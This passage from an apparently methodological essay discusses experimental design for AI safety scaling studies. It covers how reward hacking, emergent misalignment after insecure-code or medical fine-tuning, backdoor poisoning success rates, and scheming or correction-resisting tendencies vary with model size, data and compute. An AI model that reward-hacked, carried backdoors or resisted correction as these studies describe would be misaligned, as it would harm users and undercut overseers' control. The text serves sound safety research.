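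In another set of tests, Deng and colleagues changed one component of the recipe at a time: model size, answers sampled per prompt, learning rate or prompt order. Because they set the component that changed, differences in onset can be read directly as its effect. The rate of hacking before training, which they measured rather than set, was a less reliable guide to onset, since models with a higher rate didn't always reach it sooner.

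Like the one-factor trials that Yates criticized, these tests don't show whether one component's effect depends on another, for example whether a higher learning rate speeds up hacking as much in the 4B model as in the 0.6B model. The simulator can predict the result of any combination, but checking those predictions requires real runs in the missing cells.

The choice of axis also affects whether hacking appears to start earlier. Deng and colleagues found that sampling more answers per prompt can make hacking start at an earlier step, but each step then contains more answers. If the onset moved from step 200 with 16 answers per prompt to step 100 with 64 (invented numbers), hacking would start after half as many steps but twice as many answers. Steps are the relevant count for deciding when to stop a run, while the number of answers is closer to what the run costs.

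The most persuasive test was an intervention in which the researchers used the simulator to pick four prompt orders that should delay hacking, then trained real models with them. The onset of hacking came 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders. Similar runs could test KL divergence. If models of both sizes reached the onset at the same KL under different learning rates and prompt orders, KL would be a good warning signal. To show that KL is also a good quantity to limit, experimenters would have to hold it below that level in several different ways and find that hacking stayed rare each time.

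## Comparisons across released models and checkpoints

Few research groups can afford to pretrain a 70B model, so many safety researchers fine-tune released models and compare the results by size. They have to choose from the models that exist, so they can't vary size alone. A 4B Qwen model and a 70B Llama model also differ in their pretraining text, tokenizer, token budget, post-training and the learning rate that suits them. Even within a family, the developer may have changed the recipe between releases. Any of these differences can be aliased with size, and the researcher often can't add the missing cell to the design because nobody has released a model that fits it.

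### Emergent misalignment in 13 models

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may endorse violence in answers unrelated to code. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested for it in GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They trained adapters on 5,400 examples of insecure code in one pass of 43 steps, and trained a control version of each model on secure code. Another model then scored the alignment of 720 sentence completions from each version on a scale from 0 to 10. The outcome is the control's average score minus the insecure version's, so a positive number means that training on insecure code lowered alignment.

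Only two of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed a statistically significant effect with both random seeds. Three more showed it with one seed. Across all 13 models, the effect correlated with size at r = 0.67. (The published differences give a somewhat higher figure, about 0.75 with size on a log scale.)

The table lists the open models by family and size. Each entry is an average over two seeds, except the entry for the 8B Llama base model, which comes from one.

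| Family and type | 4–8B | 20–30B | 70–120B | 235B | 671B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, post-trained | 0.00 | 0.27 | – | 1.12 | – |
| Qwen3, base | – | 0.67 | – | – | – |
| Llama, post-trained | 0.20 | – | −0.02 | – | – |
| Llama, base | 0.07 | – | 1.53 | – | – |
| GPT-OSS | – | −0.97 | 0.23 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, post-trained | – | – | – | – | 3.74 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, base | – | – | – | – | 1.82 |

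Most of the cells are empty. Both DeepSeek models have 671 billion parameters, so they can't show how the effect changes with size within that family, but they contribute a lot to the correlation. A single line through all 13 models rises by about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase in size. Giving each family its own baseline lowers the slope to about 0.7 (95% interval roughly −0.2 to 1.7). Among the nine models with 120 billion parameters or fewer, the correlation is about 0.34, which could easily arise by chance. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that the largest models or differences between families could explain their result.

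The count of two in 12 also depends on a significance threshold, and a model with noisier scores needs a larger effect to pass it. With its first seed, Llama-3.1-70B had an effect of 0.99 and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051), while Qwen3-235B had an effect of 1.02 and passed easily. DeepSeek's base model had a larger effect than either, 1.34, but it was not significant.

Fine-tuning on reckless medical advice produced significant misalignment in all 12 models tested, which removes the problem of many small models scoring near zero. Misalignment also correlated more strongly with model size (r = 0.90), but the confounding remains because these are the same open models from the same families.

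### Size, family or amount of training

Every model saw the same number of examples in the same number of steps, so neither quantity can explain the differences between models. The learning rate could explain them, because Schreiber and Goldstein set it separately for each model, and some models may have changed more than others over the 43 steps as a result.

Checkpoints within each run suggest that the amount of training matters. For each run that ended misaligned, the researchers looked for the latest checkpoint without a significant effect.

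| Model | Last checkpoint without a significant effect | Share of the coding task learned by then |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Step 8 (both seeds) | 93%, 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | Steps 24 and 12 | 97%, 75% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Step 28 | 87% |
| Qwen3-30B base | Step 32 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 base | Step 36 | 99% |

(The paper gives the checkpoint interval as 5 steps, but these stopping points are all multiples of 4.)

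On average, the models had learned 93% of the task by these checkpoints, which is why Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping early. The choice of checkpoint also affects the comparison between sizes. At step 8, none of these runs showed a significant effect, so a researcher who stopped there would have found no difference between sizes, but by the end the differences were large. The smaller models might also have become misaligned with more training, but no run went beyond one pass through the data.

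Size doesn't fully explain the order of onset either. The two DeepSeek models are the same size, yet the last safe checkpoint was step 8 for one and step 36 for the other. Post-training may explain the difference, or the base model's noisier scores may have hidden an earlier effect.

Early stopping was less successful in two other tests. When models were trained on medical advice, misalignment appeared on average only 39% of the way to their final training loss, and no model got at least 90% of the way without it. Under hostile system prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time, compared with 52% to 53% for the fully trained version and 21% to 27% for the control. For this model, early stopping seems to have hidden much of the misalignment instead of preventing it.

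The evidence on learning rate comes from GPT-4o alone. Cutting the rate to 3% of the default reduced the effect from 2.38 to 0.56 points and kept 97.7% of the task performance. Because learning rate can change the effect this much at a fixed model size, per-model learning rates are a serious confounder, but one reduced rate on one model isn't enough to determine how much of the size trend they explain.

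Three additions to the design would help to decide between these explanations:

- **A large model from another family.** Llama-3.1 also exists at 405 billion parameters. If size matters, that model should show a much larger effect than Llama-3.1-70B under the same recipe. If it doesn't, DeepSeek's large effect probably has more to do with DeepSeek.
- **Longer training for small models.** Qwen3-4B could train on ten times as many distinct examples. If its effect stayed near zero, too little training would be an unlikely explanation for the original result.
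- **Several learning rates at every size.** Training each Qwen3 and Llama model at the same three rates would show whether the size trend survives when the rate is equal.

Base and post-trained models should stay in separate series, and each cell needs its own secure-code control. Two seeds are too few, because DeepSeek-V3.1's two results differed by 1.36 points, more than the whole effect in Qwen3-235B.

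### Two surveys with no size trend

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, crossed eight open models with 13 fine-tuning datasets, using one learning rate and one seed throughout. They measured eight kinds of misbehaviour and expressed each increase as a fraction of the largest possible increase.

| Model | Average increase |
|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 |
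| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 |

Schreiber and Goldstein found no clear relationship with model size, and the rank correlation in this table is about −0.1. Comparisons within families are consistent with this, since the two Gemma-3 models are tied and the larger Qwen3 model was slightly less affected than the smaller one. Earlier work they cite found the reverse for the same two Qwen3 models after medical fine-tuning, with about 42% misaligned answers at 32B and 0% to 9% at 8B. The direction of a size effect may therefore depend on the dataset or the recipe.

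This design is fully crossed, with 104 cells, but the crossed factor is the model, so size still varies along with everything else that differs between models. Using the same recipe also doesn't guarantee that every model gets the same treatment. In Qwen3.8-27B, the adapters changed the attention layers in only 16 of 64 places because the rest of the model uses a different mechanism, which Domingues and colleagues suggest may explain its near-zero result. Ministral-3-14B lost 6.7 percentage points on capability tests, so part of its high score may reflect damage to the model.

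The result makes a smooth rise across ordinary model sizes less likely. It doesn't contradict a size effect above 200 billion parameters, because the largest model here has 70 billion.

Backdoor success rates are similarly uneven. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned roughly 800 backdoored models to test whether a defender could detect the poisoning. They used six base models, drawn from four families, and four attack objectives. The table gives the percentage success rate of the strongest backdoor for each combination of base model and objective.

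| Objective | Llama 1B | Qwen 4B | OLMo 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop refusing harmful requests | 38 | 22 | 64 | 82 | 79 | 40 |
| Label harmful prompts as safe | 100 | 100 | 100 | 15 | 70 | 96 |
| Give negative answers | 83 | 85 | 5 | 71 | 75 | 8 |
| Disparage a named person | 95 | 63 | 92 | 97 | 55 | 100 |

The most informative columns in the table are the 7B and 8B models, which are almost the same size. Their success rates differ by 85 percentage points on labelling and 66 on negative answers. Something other than size must be causing these differences, which are as large as any in the table. Pairs like this show how much results vary between model families at a similar size, much as repeated seeds show how much they vary with training randomness. A trend with size across families is weak evidence that size matters unless it exceeds that variation.

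Restricting the comparison to Llama doesn't reveal a trend. From 1B to 8B to 70B, success rises and then falls for refusals, falls and then rises for labelling, falls for negative answers and barely changes for the named person. These three models also differ in more than size. They come from different Llama releases, and Hughes and colleagues trained only adapters on the 70B model because it was too big for full fine-tuning. Across the benchmark, the number of passes through the data ranged from one to six, and the poisoned share from 1% to 10%. Each entry is the best result from several settings, so the dose may differ between columns too. The table is good evidence that size alone doesn't predict whether a backdoor takes hold, but it doesn't isolate the effect of size.

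### Pretraining loss as a common axis

A possible way around these differences is to compare models by their pretraining loss, which measures how well they learned their pretraining text. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) did this for ordinary abilities in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each and tested checkpoints on 12 benchmarks. When they plotted performance against loss, the points for all three sizes fell on the same curve.

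Checkpoints taken partway through a learning-rate schedule can give misleading results, so they also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, each with a schedule that ended at its own token budget. These models had 300 million to 6 billion parameters and were trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens. Their results also largely fell on common curves. Because model size and token count varied separately, this is much better evidence than a series of models with the same ratio of tokens to parameters would be.

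On four of the benchmarks, which covered exams and maths problems, models of all three sizes stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then improved. Such an ability would seem to appear suddenly in large models if plotted against size, but the size at which it appeared would depend on how long the models had trained. The apparent threshold for emergent misalignment above 200 billion parameters could also depend on training length.

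Looking up the losses of DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama isn't a valid way to check that. Du and colleagues held the text, tokenizer and architecture fixed, and they caution that losses from different corpora aren't directly comparable. They suggest testing all models on one public text and correcting for the tokenizer. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that this is enough. It used over 6,000 checkpoints to study how a model's loss on one dataset predicts its loss on another, and plotted every model against its loss on the same validation text. It then changed one factor at a time while matching models on the other main factors.

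Changing the pretraining data shifted the curves substantially, and changing the tokenizer shifted them moderately. Architecture had little influence, and size, context length and optimizer settings had almost none. Two models with equal losses on the same text can therefore perform differently on other tasks if they learned from different data. Larger and smaller models lie on the same curve, but size still matters because larger models usually get further along it.

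Like KL divergence, loss can bring results from different models onto one curve without causing the outcome. In Du and colleagues' experiments, increasing either parameters or tokens reduced loss and improved performance. Any outcome that responds to parameters and tokens in the same proportions as loss does will fall on a single curve when plotted against loss. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues also varied the data, models with equal loss could perform differently.

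Matching models on loss can also give them unequal doses of the data that produces a safety effect. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, a 1B model trained on 200 billion tokens should have about the same loss as a 10B model trained on 31 billion. If special text made up 0.001% of both training sets, the smaller model would have seen 2 million special tokens and the larger only about 310,000. A few hundred poisoned documents among billions of tokens also barely change the average loss, so a poisoned model and a clean one can have nearly equal losses and very different backdoor rates. In the tool-calling sweep described earlier, it wasn't possible to tell which runs had learned the backdoor even from the fine-tuning loss.

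Loss is more plausible as a predictor of susceptibility, meaning the dose a model needs before the effect appears. None of the experiments described here has shown that safety-effect curves for different model sizes coincide at equal pretraining loss. The two loss studies measured only abilities and benchmark losses, and neither misalignment survey compared its models by loss. Pretraining loss may also be an unreliable predictor because most of these safety effects arise from fine-tuning, and work cited by Du and colleagues found that models with the same pretraining loss can perform differently after fine-tuning.

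### Ruling out axes and choosing a sweep

Comparing released models is a better way to disprove a simple explanation than to support one. If size alone governed an effect, two models of equal size would show it equally, whatever else differed between them. One pair in which the effect clearly differs is enough to reject that explanation, even if nobody knows which other difference is responsible. The 7B and 8B models in the backdoor table are close to such a pair. Finding an equal effect in two models of the same size is much weaker evidence, because the effects of differences in data and post-training could have cancelled out.

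Existing results can also show where a controlled sweep would be informative. For emergent misalignment, the medical data is a better starting point than insecure code because it produces the effect even in small models. The effect appears early in training, so the sweep should include checkpoints from the first few steps. Results differ between model families, which suggests sweeping several sizes within one family first, then repeating a few cells in a second.

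The published Pythia checkpoints would allow a first test of whether loss governs the safety effect, without any new pretraining. A researcher could pick checkpoints of three sizes with equal loss on the same held-out text, fine-tune each on the same special data at several learning rates, and measure the effect. Adding an earlier and a later checkpoint of each size would vary loss while size stayed fixed. If the effect was similar at equal loss and changed with loss at fixed size, training new models with complete learning-rate schedules would be worthwhile, because the larger models' matching checkpoints would come from earlier in their runs, when the learning rate was still high.

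## What a crossed sweep costs and how to make it smaller

A few large runs use most of the compute in a pretraining sweep, while the runs that separate the candidate quantities are often among those that need the least. So it's worth calculating how much compute each cell needs before choosing which to run.

### The bill for 72 models

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size. The table shows estimates of the compute for one dose and one seed, calculated by applying C ≈ 6ND to the model sizes and token counts they list. The estimates are not from their paper.

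| Model | Half the tokens | 20 tokens per parameter | Double the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600M | 2.2 × 10¹⁹ | 4.3 × 10¹⁹ | 8.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| 2B | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 4.8 × 10²⁰ | 9.6 × 10²⁰ |
| 7B | – | 5.9 × 10²¹ | – |
| 13B | – | 2.03 × 10²² | – |

The four runs in the middle column take 2.67 × 10²² operations in total, about three quarters of them in the 13B run. The four half and double runs add only 1.3 × 10²¹, under 5% of the total, yet they are the only runs that separate tokens from size. With three doses and three seeds, the whole study takes about 2.5 × 10²³ operations. A GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need roughly 175,000 hours to complete it.

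Adding runs with half and double the tokens at 7B and 13B would multiply the sweep's compute by about 3.3, mainly because of the double run at 13B. Training a 600M model on 260 billion tokens, as many as the 13B model saw, would reveal more about the effect of clean text with much less compute. It would take 9.4 × 10²⁰ operations, or 3% of the sweep's compute for one dose and seed. If the attack on that model also succeeded with 250 documents and failed with 100, the possible range for the exponent a would shrink from ±0.66 to ±0.24, though the estimate would still apply only to small models.

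The number of operations is also an imperfect measure of cost. In *Gemstones*, McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained 22 models of 50 million to 2 billion parameters with different widths and depths. Deep, narrow models reached a lower loss for the same number of operations, but wide, shallow ones reached a given loss in fewer GPU-hours.

### Five layouts compared

Suppose a researcher has enough compute to train models of 0.1B, 1B and 10B parameters. The table gives compute in units of one 1B run on 20 billion tokens (1.2 × 10²⁰ operations). Every row except the last covers one dose and one seed.

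| Layout | Cells | Cost | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line, 20 tokens per parameter | 3 | 101 | Only a + b |
| Two lines, 20 and 200 tokens per parameter | 6 | 1,111 | a and b, with a check at every size |
| Two lines, the second without the 10B model | 5 | 111 | a and b, if dilution works the same way at 10B |
| Three equal-compute sets, each with 2, 20 and 200 tokens per parameter | 9 | 303 | a and b |
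| Full grid: each size on 2, 20 and 200 billion tokens | 9 | 123 | a and b, and whether either depends on the other factor |
| Half-fraction: two levels each of size, tokens, dose and batch size | 8 | 242 | Main effects, with interactions aliased in pairs |

The full grid takes only 22% more compute than the single line, because the line already contains the grid's most compute-intensive cell. Two complete lines take eleven times as much compute as one, because the second requires training a 10B model on 2 trillion tokens. When model sizes are this far apart, crossing size with a shared list of token counts takes much less compute than crossing it with a list of token-to-parameter ratios.

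The grid's drawback is that two of its corners are far from ordinary practice. The 0.1B model trained on 200 billion tokens gets 2,000 tokens per parameter, and the 10B model trained on 2 billion gets 0.2. Leaving out the second run saves little compute but avoids a badly undertrained model. The two-ratio recipe described earlier stays closer to ordinary training, and dropping the largest model from its second line removes most of the extra compute.

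### Equal-compute sets

In an equal-compute set, larger models train on fewer tokens so that every run uses the same number of operations. Compute can't explain differences within the set. But log N rises exactly as much as log D falls, so one set determines only b − a. Finding both exponents requires sets at two or more compute budgets.

Held and colleagues trained 255 models this way, 85 on each of three text collections, with budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations. Even if every model had used the largest budget, the total would have been 2.6 × 10²² operations, less than the poisoning study used for one dose and seed.

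To measure risk, they used 28 of the 154 question sets in a collection published by Anthropic, which test for attitudes such as wanting to avoid shutdown. They grouped these sets into five clusters and recorded the average probability that a model gives to the risky answers. This average rose with compute for the self-improvement, influence and self-replication clusters. The table shows the change in the other two clusters, in percentage points per tenfold increase in compute.

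| Training text | Scheming | Resisting correction |
|---|---|---|
| CommonPile (openly licensed text) | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| DCLM (filtered web text) | −0.06 | −0.29 |
| Nemotron-CC (web text and synthetic rewrites) | +0.02 | −0.39 |

Even the largest of these changes is less than one percentage point over the hundredfold range of compute. The choice of text also matters, since resistance to correction barely moved on CommonPile.

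These trends use only the best model size at each budget. But Held and colleagues released all the models, so another researcher could score the rest on the same questions and estimate the effects of size and tokens separately, without training new models.

That analysis couldn't separate the effect of tokens from that of batch size. The researchers aimed for about 65,500 steps in every run and chose the batch size to match, so a model trained on four times the tokens normally had batches four times as large. Their learning rate also rose with the square root of the batch size, so it doubled in the same comparison. If a safety effect depended on the number of steps, the amount of data would appear to make no difference.

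### Running half of a factorial design

Four factors at two levels each give 16 cells. A fractional factorial design uses a chosen subset of them, and the standard half-fraction has eight. With the levels coded as −1 and +1, these eight cells cover every combination of size, tokens and dose, and the code for batch size in each cell is the product of the other three codes.

| Run | Size | Tokens | Dose | Batch size |
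|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1B | 20 billion | Low | Small |
| 2 | 10B | 20 billion | Low | Large |
| 3 | 1B | 200 billion | Low | Large |
| 4 | 10B | 200 billion | Low | Small |
| 5 | 1B | 20 billion | High | Large |
| 6 | 10B | 20 billion | High | Small |
| 7 | 1B | 200 billion | High | Small |
| 8 | 10B | 200 billion | High | Large |

Each level of a factor appears in four runs, balanced over the levels of the others, so all eight runs help to estimate every main effect. Each main effect is aliased only with the three-way interaction of the other factors, which is often small. The two-way interactions are aliased in pairs:

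- size × tokens with dose × batch size
- size × dose with tokens × batch size
- size × batch size with tokens × dose

Suppose the backdoor rate averages 50% in runs 1, 4, 5 and 8, and 40% in the other four. The 10-point difference could mean that clean text dilutes the backdoor less in the larger model. It could equally mean that a higher dose raises the rate more when batches are large. These eight runs can't separate the two explanations, because size and tokens have matching codes in exactly the runs where dose and batch size do. Running the other eight cells would separate them, but the sweep would then use the full 484 units.

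The half-fraction is best for screening settings such as batch size and learning rate before a sweep, when the main goal is to find which ones matter. It's a poor choice for the final test of dose against share, since the interactions of size and tokens are part of the question. It can also produce false interactions if some rates are close to 0% or 100%, because those rates can't move much further in that direction.

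### Several token counts from one run

A researcher who wants results at 20, 40 and 80 billion tokens could get them from a single long run by changing the learning rate schedule. The usual cosine schedule lowers the rate gradually over the planned length of the run, so models saved early would have misleadingly poor losses, as described earlier. In *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues (2024) instead kept the rate constant for most of the run, then branched off from saved checkpoints and lowered the rate over a short final stretch, called a cooldown. The branches matched the losses of separate cosine runs almost perfectly.

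Training each model once at the longest length, and branching off a short cooldown for each shorter length, halved both the compute and the GPU-hours for models of 33 to 360 million parameters at three training lengths. Hägele and colleagues estimate that training the models used by Hoffmann and colleagues this way would have taken 2.36 × 10²³ operations instead of 5.59 × 10²³. The saving is smaller when the lengths are further apart, because the longest run then takes up most of the compute. For half, normal and double lengths with 10% cooldowns, the total compute falls from the equivalent of 3.5 normal runs to 2.15.

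The cooldown is necessary. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), adding learning-rate decay to the runs reduced the scaling law's squared error on larger models by 98%. McLeish and colleagues estimated how the best model size grows with compute. One common fitting method gave an exponent of 0.46 from constant-rate checkpoints and 0.60 from cooled-down ones, although part of the gap may reflect the shorter runs in the cooled-down set. With a different fitting method, the results from the two sets agreed.

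Dremov, Hägele and colleagues found in *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* that different cooldown shapes produce models with different balances of bias and variance, so a sweep should use one shape throughout. The schedule that gives the lowest loss may not give the best results on other measures. In a 1B model, Hägele and colleagues found that lowering a cosine schedule to zero slightly reduced benchmark scores compared with stopping at 10% of the maximum. Nobody has shown how a cooldown changes backdoor rates, so it would be sensible to train a few cells from scratch and compare.

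Reusing runs also creates a problem for dose experiments. If a run spreads the special text evenly, dose rises in proportion to tokens, so their effects can't be separated within that run. Using several runs with different densities of special text solves this.

| Special tokens per billion | Seen after 20 billion | Seen after 40 billion | Seen after 80 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 50,000 | 100,000 | **200,000** |
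| 5,000 | 100,000 | **200,000** | 400,000 |
| 10,000 | **200,000** | 400,000 | 800,000 |

The three cells in bold have the same dose, but their total tokens vary over a fourfold range. The cooldowns need the same density of special text as the main run, because a clean cooldown would give the model extra clean training at the end.

### Borrowed checkpoints and small models

Starting from someone else's checkpoint saves far more compute. By the same 6ND estimate, training the 6.9B Pythia model for 100 more steps takes about 9 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 0.15% of a 7B run from scratch. Pythia's developers also published the optimizer's internal state, so Souly and colleagues could continue training under nearly the original conditions.

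The learning rate needs care because it differs between checkpoints of a decaying schedule. In the comparison of three Pythia checkpoints described earlier, Souly and colleagues used the schedule's lowest rate for all of them. When they used each checkpoint's original rate instead, the models learned the backdoor after roughly the same number of poisoned batches, but the results were noisier at the earliest checkpoint's higher rate. The Gemstones checkpoints, saved every 2 billion tokens, mostly avoid this problem because each model's learning rate stayed constant after a short warm-up.

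As in the Pythia comparison, all the reused training was clean and came before the special data, so this design can't test whether clean text dilutes poison mixed into it.

The other large saving is to cross the factors only in small models. The main risk is poor tuning. Lourie and colleagues sampled training settings at random and found that 7.9% came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss for models with 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher would need about 37 random tries at the smaller size, and 10 at the larger, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one such setting.

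Lourie and colleagues couldn't reliably estimate a scaling law for loss with 16 settings per model size, and got an accurate one only with 256. At 20 tokens per parameter, 256 runs of a 4-million-parameter model use less than 1% of the compute of a single 1B run. They caution that small errors compound when a law fitted to small models is extrapolated, so a large run is still needed. A safety effect that appears only in large models also wouldn't show up in the small ones.

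### Checkpoints are not independent runs

Agricultural experiments often combine a treatment that is hard to change, such as irrigation, with one that is easy to change, such as crop variety. The researcher irrigates whole plots and grows several varieties within each, which is called a split-plot design. In a training sweep, each run is a whole plot because it has one model size and one seed. The checkpoints within the run are the subplots.

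There are then two sources of noise. Each run differs from others of its kind by a random amount that affects all its checkpoints, and each checkpoint also varies a little by itself. If these have standard deviations σ_run and σ_check, the average over r runs with m checkpoints each has variance

σ_run²/r + σ_check²/(r·m).

More checkpoints reduce only the second term. Suppose σ_run is 12 percentage points, σ_check is 5, and each of two model sizes has three runs with ten checkpoints each. The difference between the sizes then has a standard error of 9.9 points. An analysis that treats the 30 checkpoints per size as independent would give 3.4 points, so a gap of 10 points would appear to be three standard errors when it is only one. With six runs in total, the gap would have to be about 27 points to be significant at the 5% level.

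Comparisons within runs are much more precise. The difference between an early and a late checkpoint, averaged over three runs, has a standard error of only 4.1 points because each run's own deviation cancels out. Checkpoints are therefore useful for measuring how the effect changes during training, and whether that change differs between large and small models, but they add little when comparing the effect's overall level across model sizes.

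The formula assumes that any two checkpoints in a run are equally correlated, but neighbouring checkpoints are usually more correlated than distant ones. A simple fix is to reduce each run to one number, such as the dose at which the backdoor rate first reaches 40%, and analyse those numbers. Cooldown branches from the same main run also count as one run.

### More seeds or more cells

Suppose the budget allows 12 runs of equal cost to measure how an effect changes with log D. Six runs at each end of the range give the most precise slope but can't show whether the relationship is curved. Four runs at each of three token counts can, though the slope's standard error is 22% larger. With one run at each of twelve token counts, the standard error is 59% larger than in the two-end design. That design also doesn't measure seed noise directly, so a researcher can't easily tell noise from a badly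 chosen formula. A few well-spaced token counts with several seeds each are usually the better choice.

Runs rarely take equal amounts of compute, though. The nine 13B runs in the poisoning study account for 72% of its compute. Using two seeds at that size instead of three would have saved 6.1 × 10²² operations. Nine runs of the 7B model on 35 billion tokens, a quarter of the usual number, would have used only 1.3 × 10²² operations and given some direct evidence about clean text at 7B.

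Seed noise can change with model size, so it shouldn't be measured only in small models, even though extra seeds take less compute there. In the agentic backdoor experiments, final success rates spanned 59 percentage points for the 1.7B model and 9 for the 4B model. Running at least two seeds at the largest size is worth the extra compute.

### A staged plan

It's wasteful to fix the whole sweep in advance, because early results show which later runs would be informative. *Spend Less, Fit Better* (Li, Li et al., 2026) automates the choice of runs for ordinary scaling laws. Its method keeps several plausible fits to the results so far. For each possible next run, it estimates how much the result would reduce uncertainty about the models the researcher wants to predict, both within each fit and between fits that disagree. It then divides that reduction by the run's cost to the power 0.4, so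 a run that costs 100 times as much needs 6.3 times the estimated reduction to score the same.

On 65 scaling-law problems built from existing experiments, the method was often nearly as accurate as using all the runs, with about 10% of the compute. None of the problems involved a safety effect, and seed noise may be much larger for backdoors than for loss. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) instead saves compute by putting less into models that are unlikely to be compute-optimal. That would be a mistake in a crossed sweep, because the inefficient models with unusual token ratios are often the ones that distinguish the candidate quantities.

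For a backdoor, the first stage could cross 0.1B and 0.3B models with 2 and 6 billion tokens, using four doses and three seeds. These 48 runs take about 2 units in total, and trying ten training settings in each of the four size–token combinations adds 1.6. With the 12-point seed noise used above, this stage would estimate a and b with standard errors of about 0.2. If dose alone governs the effect, that is precise enough to rule out a share or dose-per-parameter explanation, but not a milder alternative such as a = 0.3 and b = −0.3.

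The second stage is to score the rivals on the pilot's results and work out what the surviving ones predict for possible next runs. In this example, every run has 200,000 special tokens, and the rate changes by 40 points for every tenfold change in dose. The number of seeds is the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

| Next run | Cost per seed | If dose alone governs | If a = 0.3, b = −0.3 | Seeds needed | Total cost |
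|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1B, 200 billion tokens | 1 | 40% | 16% | 2 | 2 |
| 1B, 200 billion tokens | 10 | 40% | 28% | 8 | 80 |
| 10B, 20 billion tokens | 10 | 40% | 52% | 8 | 80 |
| 10B, 200 billion tokens | 100 | 40% | 40% | No number is enough | – |

The heavily trained 0.1B model is the obvious next step because it separates the two explanations for 2 units, though only in a very small model. The third stage tests the result at a large size. Eight seeds of the 10B model on 20 billion tokens use less compute than a single run on 200 billion, which couldn't separate the explanations. If the predictions differed by 34 points or more, one large run would be enough.

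Whether the third stage is worth running depends on which models the researcher wants to forecast. At 20 tokens per parameter, the two explanations predict the same required dose for every model, so a developer who always trains at that ratio does not need to choose between them. At 2,000 tokens per parameter, their predictions differ by a factor of four. If the large model's rate matches neither prediction, training a 3B model on 20 billion tokens would take 3 units per seed and would help find the size at which the pilot's pattern stops holding.

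## How to report a crossed sweep

Few readers can repeat a crossed sweep, because the large runs take too much compute. They can still check its conclusion if the researchers publish the settings and results of every run. Audits of ordinary scaling-law papers show how often these details are missing and which omissions cause problems.

### What scaling-law papers leave out

In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling and counted how many gave the details needed to reproduce their results.

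| Detail | Papers that gave it |
|---|---|
| A fitted scaling law | 45 |
| The training setup | 40 |
| Definitions of the variables | 36 |
| The evaluation method | 29 |
| The curve-fitting method | 28 |
| Analysis code | 19 |
| Scores or checkpoints for the models | 17 |

To see whether such details matter, Li and colleagues fitted scaling laws to three sets of runs, including their own models of 12 million to 1 billion parameters, and changed one choice at a time. They got very different laws depending on whether every model used the learning rate that suited the 1B model, the rate that suited the 12M model, or its own best rate.

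The range of runs also affected the result. Keeping only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter put the best ratio for large compute budgets below 18, and keeping only runs with at least 22 put it above 22. A reader who sees only the final ratio can't tell how much the choice of runs affected it. But estimating compute as 6ND made no visible difference.

They recommend a fixed learning rate, or one that follows a set formula in model size, because picking the best of several rates for each model gave less stable fits. They suspect that a coarse list of rates leaves some models further from their true optimum than others, but they couldn't test this fully. A safety sweep that compares model sizes at several rates could have the same problem, so its report should list every rate tried.

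### The third Chinchilla estimate

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best balance between model size and data in three ways. Two supported the 20 tokens per parameter used for Chinchilla, but the formula from the third implied about 70. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues tried to find out why in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They didn't have the losses of individual runs, so they recovered them from the colours of the dots in a published figure, to an accuracy of about 0.01.

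Besiroglu and colleagues found two causes. Hoffmann and colleagues reported the data exponent as 0.28 instead of 0.2849, which changes the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Their curve-fitting search also stopped too early because they averaged the fitting error over runs instead of summing it. The early stop produced a confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for one exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that an interval this narrow would require about 600,000 runs, and the original study probably had fewer than 500.

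Their own fit gives about 20 tokens per parameter, so the main recommendation still holds. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also concludes that it is robust. But the dispute would have been much easier to settle if the Chinchilla paper had reported the loss of each run and the unrounded exponents, which appeared only as comments in its source files. Rounding the exponent a in the required-dose formula the same way would change the predicted dose by 13% at 100 billion tokens.

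### Why two scaling laws disagreed

Kaplan and colleagues favoured larger models, while Hoffmann and colleagues favoured equal growth in size and data. To explain the difference, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's result and then corrected one feature of the setup at a time. The table gives, for two training datasets, the exponent a in the rule that the best model size grows as C^a, where C is training compute.

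| Setup | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.864 | 0.835 |
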